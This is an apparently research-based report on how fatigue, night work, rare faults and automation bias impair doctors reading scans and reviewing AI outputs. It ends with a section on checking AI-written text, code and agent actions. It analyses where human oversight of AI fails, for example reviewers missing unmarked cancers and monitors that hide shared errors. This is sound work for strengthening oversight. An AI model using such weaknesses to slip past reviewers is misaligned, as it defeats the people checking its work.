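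Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a reader who raises false alarms on 20% of cases without a fracture would catch about 80% of fractures before work and 74% after it. That is a moderate loss, about six more misses for every 100 fractures. The readers don't seem to have been rushing. According to Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, eye tracking on some of the images showed that readers viewed them for longer after work and took longer to first look at the fracture.

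*Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012) describes a second experiment, which tested 44 readers on 100 short chest CT sequences, half with a nodule. Accuracy again fell after a day's work, though Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that only the trainees got worse, from 79% to 75%. The sequences scrolled past at a preset speed, and the researchers suggest that readers who control the display may cope better with fatigue.

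In a third study, 20 radiologists read CT scans of badly injured patients after eight hours of work. Their AUC for major fractures was 0.945, compared with 0.944 for rested readers. This is only limited evidence that fatigue had no effect, because the rested readers were a different group, taken from earlier studies, and major fractures may be so easy to detect that a small loss of accuracy would not show.

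None of the three studies checked whether the most tired readers made the most errors. They therefore can't show whether eye strain or mental fatigue caused the drop, and they don't provide a fatigue score that hospitals could use to decide when to send a reader home.

Results from real shifts also suggest that tiredness affects less experienced people more. The Hospitalist (2022) describes an analysis by Michael Bernstein and colleagues of 97,671 screening mammograms read by 18 radiologists. Some were ordinary mammograms and others were tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers and produces hundreds of images instead of four. Among radiologists with less than five years' experience since training, the odds of a false alarm on tomosynthesis rose by about 12% with each hour, which would nearly double the odds over six hours. Among more experienced radiologists, they rose by 1.6%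 an hour.

The researchers think the junior radiologists were compensating for tiredness by calling back a wider range of women. If so, long days led to unnecessary tests for healthy women, a harm that would not show up in a study that counted only missed cancers. However, the researchers knew only the time of day, not when each radiologist had started work. The effect shrank when fewer women came for screening during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to AuntMinnie's *Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?*. This suggests that the number of cases matters as well as the hour, although the pandemic also changed much else in hospitals.

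Major errors seem to become more common late in very long shifts. In a study of 8,062 images that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch made major errors in 2% of reports during the last two hours and in 1% earlier. This fits the teleradiology data, in which errors came about nine hours into a shift on average.

### Errors on the night shift

Maitray Patel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic studied 10,090 CT scans read outside normal working hours (*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, 2020). The readers were 32 fellows, radiologists who had finished their general training and were specialising further. Senior colleagues reread every scan within ten hours and counted a discrepancy as an error if it affected the patient's care. The fellows made errors on 2.0% of daytime scans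 and 3.0% of night scans.

At the daytime rate, the fellows would have made about 158 errors on their night scans instead of 240. About 70% of the 82 extra errors came in the second half of the night assignment, when the error rate reached 3.7%. By then the fellows had been working longer and it was closer to dawn, so the increase could be due to the length of the shift, the body clock or both.

Too much work is an unlikely explanation for the higher error rate at night. The fellows had less to do at night than by day, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*, and Patel's team suspects a disturbed body clock. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the fellows had at least 11 hours off before each assignment and worked no more than five in a row, followed by at least 48 hours off. This rest evidently did not reduce night errors to the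 daytime rate. Differences between patients may explain part of the gap, because people who need a scan at three in the morning may be sicker than those scanned on a Sunday afternoon.

Ten of the 32 fellows did better at night, but the numbers are too small to support the argument, made by opponents of mandated limits, that radiologists should therefore be treated individually. The fellows made only 44 daytime errors between them, or 1.4 each. If they all read the same number of scans and had true error rates of 2% by day and 3% by night, about nine of the 32 would look better at night by chance. The ten fellows would probably not continue to do better at night if a hospital gave them more night shifts.

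In a smaller experiment, 12 radiologists read bone x-rays on a normal day and again on the morning after a night shift. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806. The radiologists read test images both times, so sicker night patients can't explain the drop. It is much larger than the drop after an ordinary working day, but a larger study needs to confirm it.

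Not every study finds that night work increases errors. Huhtanen's *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts compared with the day, although trainees made more errors at night. Overall, the case for extra checks on night work is reasonably good, and is strongest for trainees and the last hours before morning.

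### Does attention fade during a session?

The idea of a vigilance decrement comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two places instead of one. They missed more of these jumps after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

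Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers lose concentration in breast screening. In England, two people read every woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. If both read the batch in the same order and lose concentration, neither is fully attentive by the last women's mammograms. Having one of them read the batch backwards means that at least one reader is still fresh for those women.

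The trial, CO-OPS, randomly assigned batches at 46 screening centres to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. It covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, which excludes the gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, that the researchers had designed the trial to detect. Reading in opposite orders also didn't make the two readers disagree more often, as would be expected if one was alert while the other was not.

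A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so perhaps attention had no time to fade. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not change significantly. The researchers recommend that screening programmes let readers choose their own breaks and work through several batches in a row.

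That is probably good advice, but the result doesn't rule out a real drop in detection. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five extra women. Over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate implies a fall of about 4% over 100 cases, so the two studies' data agree more closely than their conclusions do.

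After 100 cases, the Norwegian readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women but also raised ten fewer false alarms, or 50 fewer for each additional cancer missed. Failing attention would not obviously reduce false alarms, so it seems more likely that the readers had become reluctant to recall women.

Controlling their own pace may protect mammogram readers. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a radar blip disappears. The English readers could also stop when they liked, so the longest sessions may come from people who still felt fresh. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviewers whose employer decides when they rest. A doctor who approves draft letters controls the pace much as a mammogram reader does, but someone who watches an AI agent act in real time, with a few seconds to stop it, is closer to the radar operator.

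Results from laboratory sessions are more mixed. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six earlier experiments, combining two of them. The table shows the estimated change from the start of a session to its end. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in accuracy.

| Task | Cases per session | Time per case | Catch rate | Sound cases correctly passed |
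|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | −16% | +15 points* | +8 points* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −23% | −7 points | +7 points |
| Bone x-rays | 60 | −18% | −1 point | +27 points* |
| Chest x-rays | 100 | Not recorded | −8 points* | +5 points |
| Chest CT | 100 | −9% | −41 points* | +3 points |

Readers sped up by 9–23% wherever the researchers could measure their speed, but only two of the five catch rates fell significantly and one rose. The surprisingly large loss of 41 points comes from Krupinski's CT experiment, in which the trainees lost only four points between morning and evening. The preset scrolling speed may have made the task more like radar monitoring. But most of the experiments used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have come later, and none was designed to measure changes within a session.

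#### An experiment with breaks

In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) had 45 British mammogram readers each examine 40 tomosynthesis cases, 19 of them cancers, in a session of nearly two hours. Readers at the first three centres took a break every 40 minutes, typically for about eight minutes. Readers at the other three centres worked straight through, except for one who needed a break and joined the group that took them.

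Without breaks, the readers' blinks became longer and their eyes reopened more slowly as the session went on, both signs of fatigue. Neither changed significantly with breaks. Self-rated fatigue rose by 33 points on a 100-point scale with breaks and 44 without, but the readers with breaks started more tired (32 against 24), so both groups ended at about the same level.

Accuracy was 87% in both groups. Without breaks, the typical catch rate fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20, while it stayed at 92% with breaks. Each half of the session contained only about ten cancers, so this fall amounts to one cancer for a typical reader and could easily be chance. The study is fairly good evidence that breaks reduce the physical signs of fatigue, but it is too small to rule out that they also reduce errors. Its readers were experienced and knew they were taking a test.

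### Why people miss rare faults

After a long run of normal cases, a reviewer comes to expect another one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. As Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recount in their reanalysis, people missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when only 1% of the images contained a target than when 50% did. In a later experiment with novices, the miss rate climbed during the session when 2% of bags contained a target, but not when targets were common. In a study that didn't vary how common targets were, that rise would look just like a vigilance decrement.

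Wolfe explains the effect with two thresholds: how suspicious an item must look before the searcher reports it, and how long the searcher looks before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence and give up sooner.

Demanding more evidence can even be rational. Take the same two bell curves of suspicion, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If a share p of cases is faulty, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total should reject a case when its suspicion exceeds

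threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d

measured from the centre of the sound cases. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d of about 2. If half of all cases are faulty, the best threshold catches 84% of the faults. If 10% are faulty it catches 46%, and if 1% are faulty it catches only 10%. The reviewer's ability to tell faulty from sound cases is the same throughout.

Real reviewers should not go nearly this far, because a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm. But an employer who judged them by their total number of mistakes would push them in that direction.

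The evidence from radiology is mixed. Researchers have found a prevalence effect when readers look for blood clots in the arteries of the lungs and for nodules on chest x-rays. Another study varied the share of abnormal chest x-rays between 2% and 28% and found no effect. That range is narrower than in Wolfe's first experiment and may have been too small to produce one. Radiologists may also keep the expectations of their normal work during a short test.

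### Why a more reliable system is harder to check

A reviewer whose only job is to catch an AI system's mistakes has fewer to find as the system improves. If 1% of drafts are faulty, a doctor who reviews 50 a day and catches 90% of the faulty ones will find one about every two days. At 0.1%, the doctor will find one about every 22 working days, with more than a thousand sound drafts in between.

If 10,000 outputs contained 1,000 faults, the reviewer who minimises total mistakes would catch about 460 and let 540 through. If a better system reduced the faults to 100, this reviewer would catch about 10 and let 90 through. The outputs that reach patients or customers would be much safer, but review would add almost nothing to their safety. An organisation might still count on the reviewer to stop half the faults, when the reviewer would now stop only about a tenth.

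Improving a system can also leave more faults after review, but only if the share of faults that reviewers miss grows faster than the number of faults shrinks. For instance, if a system produced half as many faults but reviewers went from missing 10% of them to missing 25%, more faults would remain. When faults are already uncommon, making them rarer may not reduce detection that much by itself, but reviewers' growing trust in the system could reduce it further.

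The prevalence effect depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A radiologist who searches the whole scan for disease will encounter it just as often when the software improves. The problem arises when the reviewer only checks the software's answers, because errors become rarer as the software gets better. AI could also make targets more common. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that software which removed the easy normal scans would leave readers with a higher share of abnormal ones, which should raise their catch rate. However, the remaining scans would be harder and might tire readers more. Somebody would also have to check that the software was removing only normal scans.

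### Which remedies reduce errors

The most direct evidence is for a second reading. The senior radiologists at the Mayo Clinic reread 7,895 night scans and found 240 errors, or one for every 33 scans. The rate was one in 27 for scans from the second half of the night and one in 50 for daytime scans. A hospital that can't reread everything could therefore start with the late-night scans. Rereading helps less with urgent cases such as a brain haemorrhage, because the correction may come hours after a doctor has acted on the first report.

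Short bursts in which targets are common have reduced the prevalence effect, but the evidence comes from laboratory searches, not hospitals. Deliberately planted faults might similarly help people who check AI outputs, if there were enough of them to change what reviewers expect.

Reversing the order of cases is the only remedy here that researchers have tested in a very large randomised trial, and it did not increase cancer detection. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton say that nobody has robustly tested break schedules, caffeine, workstation design or room lighting as remedies for fatigue in real clinical work. They see more promise in changing the length and timing of shifts, or in moving the most critical tasks to the start of the day. Both ideas are plausible but lack trial evidence in radiology.

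Other common advice has been shown at most to improve comfort or alertness. Krupinski recommends looking at something at least 20 feet away for 20 seconds every 20 minutes, and using eye drops for dry eyes. She also suggests standing to read, because five radiologists had a higher heart rate and blood pressure when they stood. That may mean they were more alert, but the study she cites compared vital signs rather than errors.

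These measures cost little, and employers should probably offer them anyway. Compulsory breaks may do harm. In the English screening data, readers recalled more women after a break of at least 20 minutes, and the rate then fell again as they worked. In a programme that screens two million women a year, recalling women at the rate seen at the start of a session, rather than at the 200th case, would mean 28,400 more false alarms. Forcing mammogram readers to stop every half hour would keep them near the higher rate, and there is no good evidence that they would find more cancers.

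## Radiologists and pathologists checking AI findings

Nearly all the experiments on screens, time and fatigue tested readers working without AI. AI advice could make these conditions matter less, because software that marks a tumour can alert a tired or hurried reader. It could also make them matter more, because finding tumours the software missed takes time and attention to search the unmarked areas, and the advice discourages that search.

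Marks on an image change where the reader looks. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas of a mammogram and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. But a tumour that the software misses lies in the area that now gets less attention, where the software has partly replaced the reader's own search. Advice can also *anchor* a decision, keeping the final judgement too close to an answer the reader has already seen.

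### Mammogram readers given false scores

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

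| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. On these figures, the inexperienced group would have rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion. Suggestions of too high a category also swayed the inexperienced readers most, and following them in practice would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

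The experiment probably overstates the danger in an ordinary clinic. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the 12 images may simply have been harder, which would explain some of the gap. Some wrong categories would not change a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. Dratsch thinks that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). If so, the effect should be smaller when a real patient depends on the answer.

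*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern matches Dratsch's. Experts seem fairly good at rejecting a false mark when they can judge the spot for themselves.

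### Cancers that the software misses

Cancers that the AI misses are harder to catch than its false marks, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied such misses with ten British screening readers who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

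Readers also made fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain so many extra misses, unless the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumour. Some readers probably saw the cancer but were reassured because it wasn't marked.

Surprisingly, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI on the 14 healthy women the software had wrongly marked. They correctly passed 39% of these women with AI and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried three marks, with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on her without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

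Readers therefore became less willing to recall women in both groups, and this general reluctance could account for much of the drop in the catch rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a fall in false alarms from 79% to 61% implies a stricter threshold for recall, which alone would cut the catch rate from 71% to about 51%. The missing marks would then explain the remaining 12 points. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the experiment can't show how much each cause contributed because everyone read with AI second.

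*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study tested only one company's product. The software was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, a much higher error rate than in practice. A reader who has seen it give correct results thousands of times may trust it more than these readers did.

Taib's team wants companies to set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. The obvious way to do this is to lower the threshold for marking a place, but that adds marks, which take time to check. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The team recognises this and advises against increasing the number of marks, so companies would need better software as well as a lower threshold.

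### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time available, which neither Dratsch nor Taib did. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure for some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts judged 20 images unaided, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

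With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The larger improvement under the time limit could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that advice helps hurried people more. The experts also always did the AI round second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Some individual decisions got worse even though the average improved. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, agreeing with it. In 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side. Harmful switches slightly outnumbered helpful ones, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

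The 7% figure includes all the cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the share of experts who gave way when they were right and the AI was wrong must be higher. But some experts would have changed their estimates on a second look even without advice.

These harmful reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, occurring in 19 of 280 judgements in each condition. The final estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points off, compared with 19), but they varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

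There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate ≈ constant + w₁ × expert's unaided estimate + w₂ × AI estimate

Without a time limit, w₁ was 0.57 and w₂, the weight on the AI's estimate, was 0.41. With ten seconds per image, w₁ was 0.50 and w₂ was 0.48. An AI estimate that is 20 points too high therefore raises the final answer by about 8 points without a time limit and by nearly 10 points with the ten-second limit.

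Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that about half the weight is reasonable when the advice is sound and independent. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, although by less. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts relied on it more if they felt more confident while using it, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the answer.

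The experiment somewhat supports protecting review time when AI supplies an estimate. However, the effect is modest, and a ten-second countdown differs from the pressure of a long list of patients.

### Showing the answer before or after the reader's own judgement

A hospital can also choose when readers see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the areas that most influenced the software. The rounds were at least a month apart. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

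When the false recommendation came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When it came after their own reading, they abandoned a correct judgement for it in 61 of 180 (34%). Committing to an answer first seems to have made almost no difference, but the sample is small. Even if all the readings were independent, the data would fit anything from a 12-point benefit to an 8-point harm. The first figure may also include mistakes that readers would have made without AI, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

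Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to read the images before they open the AI output, and says this is the protection against anchoring that takes the least effort. His own experiment gives that claim little support, but it tested cases where the AI assigned the wrong category, not cases where it failed to mark a finding. Reading first seems most likely to help when a mark is missing, because readers search the whole image before the software can influence where they look.

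Reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that showing the marks after the radiologist's own reading adds 78 seconds per case, while showing them from the start saves 11 seconds. For a radiologist with 34 scans a day, that would mean losing about 44 minutes with the first arrangement and saving about six with the second, though neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

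Studies of other tasks differ on whether AI makes reading faster. The table compares *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, with *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*. It gives mean reading times for the mammograms and median times for the brain scans.

| Task and reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
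| Mammogram, consultants | 81 s | 70 s |
| Mammogram, senior residents | 58 s | 50 s |
| Mammogram, junior residents | 70 s | 50 s |
| Brain scan, senior radiologist | 89 s | 103 s |
| Brain scan, junior radiologist | 107 s | 122 s |

The junior residents in Singapore saved the most time, and Dratsch's experiment suggests that inexperienced readers are also the most likely to accept a wrong answer. If a department raised its daily quota to match the time saved, its least experienced reviewers might therefore lose the time they need to check the software's answers.

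AI may not save radiologists much time. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. Most of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but pooling the comparable ones showed no overall reduction. More than half of the 48 had declared or potential conflicts of interest. Lexa wants national workload limits, which gives him a reason to doubt that software will solve the problem, but the pooled result does not depend on his view.

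Heatmaps gave the most encouraging result in Pesapane's experiment. They roughly halved the share of cases in which readers followed a false recommendation, to 18% when the AI came first and 17% when it came second. But the heatmap round always came last, after the readers had seen every mammogram twice. The researchers had also falsified the recommendations, so if the heatmaps still showed the software's original findings, they would have helped expose the false answers. A genuine software error, however, may come with a heatmap that supports it. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

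None of these experiments tested a display that hides the AI result until the reader asks for it. Such a display would save time on cases where the reader doesn't want help, but a reader who misses a tumour and is confident in that reading has no reason to ask.

Another option is to treat the AI as a separate reader and discuss any disagreement afterwards. The trade outlet DOTmed describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, in which software read the mammograms of about 55,000 women alongside two radiologists. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed whether to recall her.

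Under this arrangement, radiologists may instead have been too quick to dismiss the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, but just 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the women they recalled, 3.4% of the first group had cancer, compared with 22% of the second. They therefore found about five cancers per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone and about ten per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone. Only follow-up of the women they did not recall can show how many cancers they missed.

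### Screening trials with less reading

Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, is a reason for caution about AI in screening. American hospitals adopted it widely for mammography, and insurers paid for it. Pesapane recounts that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Researchers usually blame the software's technical limits, but his team suspects that radiologists' reliance on its marks also contributed.

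Newer systems have done better on average. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 studies in which clinicians looked for cancer on x-rays, CT or MRI. With AI, the share of cancers they caught rose from 67% to 79%, and the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared rose from 82% to 87%. Because both rates rose, the improvement can't be explained by clinicians simply flagging more cases. But there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the wider review, and on average about half of the patients in those 34 studies had cancer.

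MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, avoids the second problem because it took place in ordinary screening. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the trial's earlier results as 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected. A 44% reduction implies that roughly seven in eight women in the AI group had a single reader.

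The trial's final results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This rules out a 20% increase, as the trial required, but doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

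The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the other group. The rise in the catch rate needs careful interpretation because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have grown too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Still, any cancer that a radiologist missed because the software had not marked it counted against the AI group if it came to light in that period, and the AI group did at least about as well as the other group with far less reading.

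MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can drop some second readings when it uses software that has passed such a trial, but it does not support giving the remaining reader less time. Sorting mammograms by risk also does not make cancer common enough to remove the prevalence effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe's calculation that removing half of the mammograms would raise the share of women with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

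### How detection can improve while AI errors get harder to catch

MASAI and Taib's experiment are compatible because they measure different things. MASAI counts all cancers, while Taib's most striking result concerns only those that the software missed. If the software marks a share *a* of cancers, then

overall catch rate = a × (catch rate with a correct mark) + (1 − a) × (catch rate without one)

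Suppose that radiologists catch 71% of cancers unaided. With AI, they catch 90% of those the software marks (an invented figure) and 39% of those it misses, as in Taib's experiment. If the software marks 900 out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologists catch 810 of those and 39 of the other 100, for a total of 849 instead of 710. But the 100 women whose cancers the software missed are worse off as a group, because unaided radiologists would have found 71 of their cancers instead of 39.

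On the same assumptions, the software helps radiologists only if it marks at least about 63% of cancers. If it marked only 60%, radiologists would catch 696 cancers out of 1,000, or 14 fewer than without it. In Taib's test set, the software marked 26 of 40 cancers (65%), which is close to the 63% threshold.

A hospital that wants to find more cancers should mainly care about the total of 849, but a regulator who requires sign-off as protection against software errors should care about the 39 out of 100. A successful screening trial does not prove that this protection works. The difference becomes important if the software gets worse, for example after an update, because radiologists would then be least likely to catch its errors just as those errors became more common.

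Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, also warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance. According to Hall, she recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

### What the ACR–SIIM parameter asks of hospitals

The profession's new guidance takes a similar approach. The council of the American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The college wrote it with SIIM, an imaging informatics society, and describes it as the first of its kind. Under the college's usual timetable, it took effect on 1 October 2026. Like the college's standards for screens, it is guidance rather than law.

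The American College of Radiology's practice parameter for imaging AI recommends that each site set up a group to oversee its AI, keep a list of the tools and versions in use, and test each tool locally before using it on patients. Sites should then monitor the tools for declining performance and decide in advance when to switch them off. The version submitted to the college's council for approval, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also recommends that only physicians who could do the same work without the AI use it. Under that version, sites should retrain users after each new release and log when users accept, reject or override an output. The adopted text may differ.

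These demands are sensible but mostly concern the software. The version put to the council sets no minimum reading time or workload limit, and doesn't specify whether the reader should see the AI's answer first. It also doesn't require sites to measure how many of the AI's errors their radiologists catch.

The college's monitoring service, Assess-AI, could hide automation bias. It compares the AI's outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, and sites can investigate the cases where the two differ. If the software misses a haemorrhage and the radiologist does too, the report matches the AI's output and the case looks like a success. The software will therefore appear more accurate when radiologists accept its wrong answers more readily.

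Pesapane's team recommends recording the radiologist's judgement before the AI's answer appears. This would be useful even if reading first did nothing to reduce anchoring, because a hospital could then identify the cases in which a radiologist changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer and have someone else reread them. The hospital would still need cases with known answers to find the errors that the radiologist and the AI both made from the start.

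## Checking AI-written text, code and agent actions

Black type on a white page stays easy to read even in a bright office, so screen brightness and calibration hardly matter for text or code. A reviewer of AI-written text, code or agent actions needs good evidence, much as a reviewer of images needs a good image. That evidence might be the patient's record shown beside a draft letter, all the changed files beside the summary of a code change, or the log of an agent's past actions beside its request to take another. Without it, a reviewer can judge only whether the output is plausible, and AI-written text is usually plausible even when it is wrong.

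Limited time, tiredness and the rarity of faults may affect people checking text and code as much as people checking scans. But many studies of text and code measure how much people approve or edit, and few count the faults they miss.

### Seeing the source beside the draft

Omissions are hard to notice in a draft and are probably more common than invented facts. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences of AI-written summaries and found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. Errors that look rare per sentence can be fairly common per document. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes (programs that write up a consultation from a recording) and found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

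Reviewers with access to the source may still miss omissions, though the evidence here comes from a machine reviewer. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers took sound clinical notes, removed one fact from some and added or altered content in others. A language model then compared each note with the consultation transcript and scored it for accuracy and completeness. It caught 59% of the notes with added or altered content but only 5% of those with a missing fact. It also flagged 6% of the sound notes, so it was no better than chance at finding omissions.

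The model did better when told to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, and when given more room to reason. It then caught 37% of the omissions and still wrongly flagged about 6% of sound notes.

Doctors differ from language models, but they have much the same difficulty noticing what a draft leaves out. If the screen listed the main facts from the patient's record, a doctor could check the draft for each one. But a fact missing from the list would be even easier to overlook, much like a tumour that detection software leaves unmarked.

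*CARE* (2026) describes a small test of a similar idea. Three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, sometimes with flags on important source sentences that the summary seemed to have left out. The clinicians' own detection of omissions was 9.9 percentage points higher with the flags, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised answers to patients partly by instructing a language model, which didn't follow their instructions exactly in five instances. The doctors said that highlighted changes helped them catch such errors quickly. Highlighting seems sensible and easy to add, but it can't reveal an error left unchanged from the first draft.

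### Doctors who check drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of sign-off on AI-written text. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these on average. Only one doctor corrected all four.

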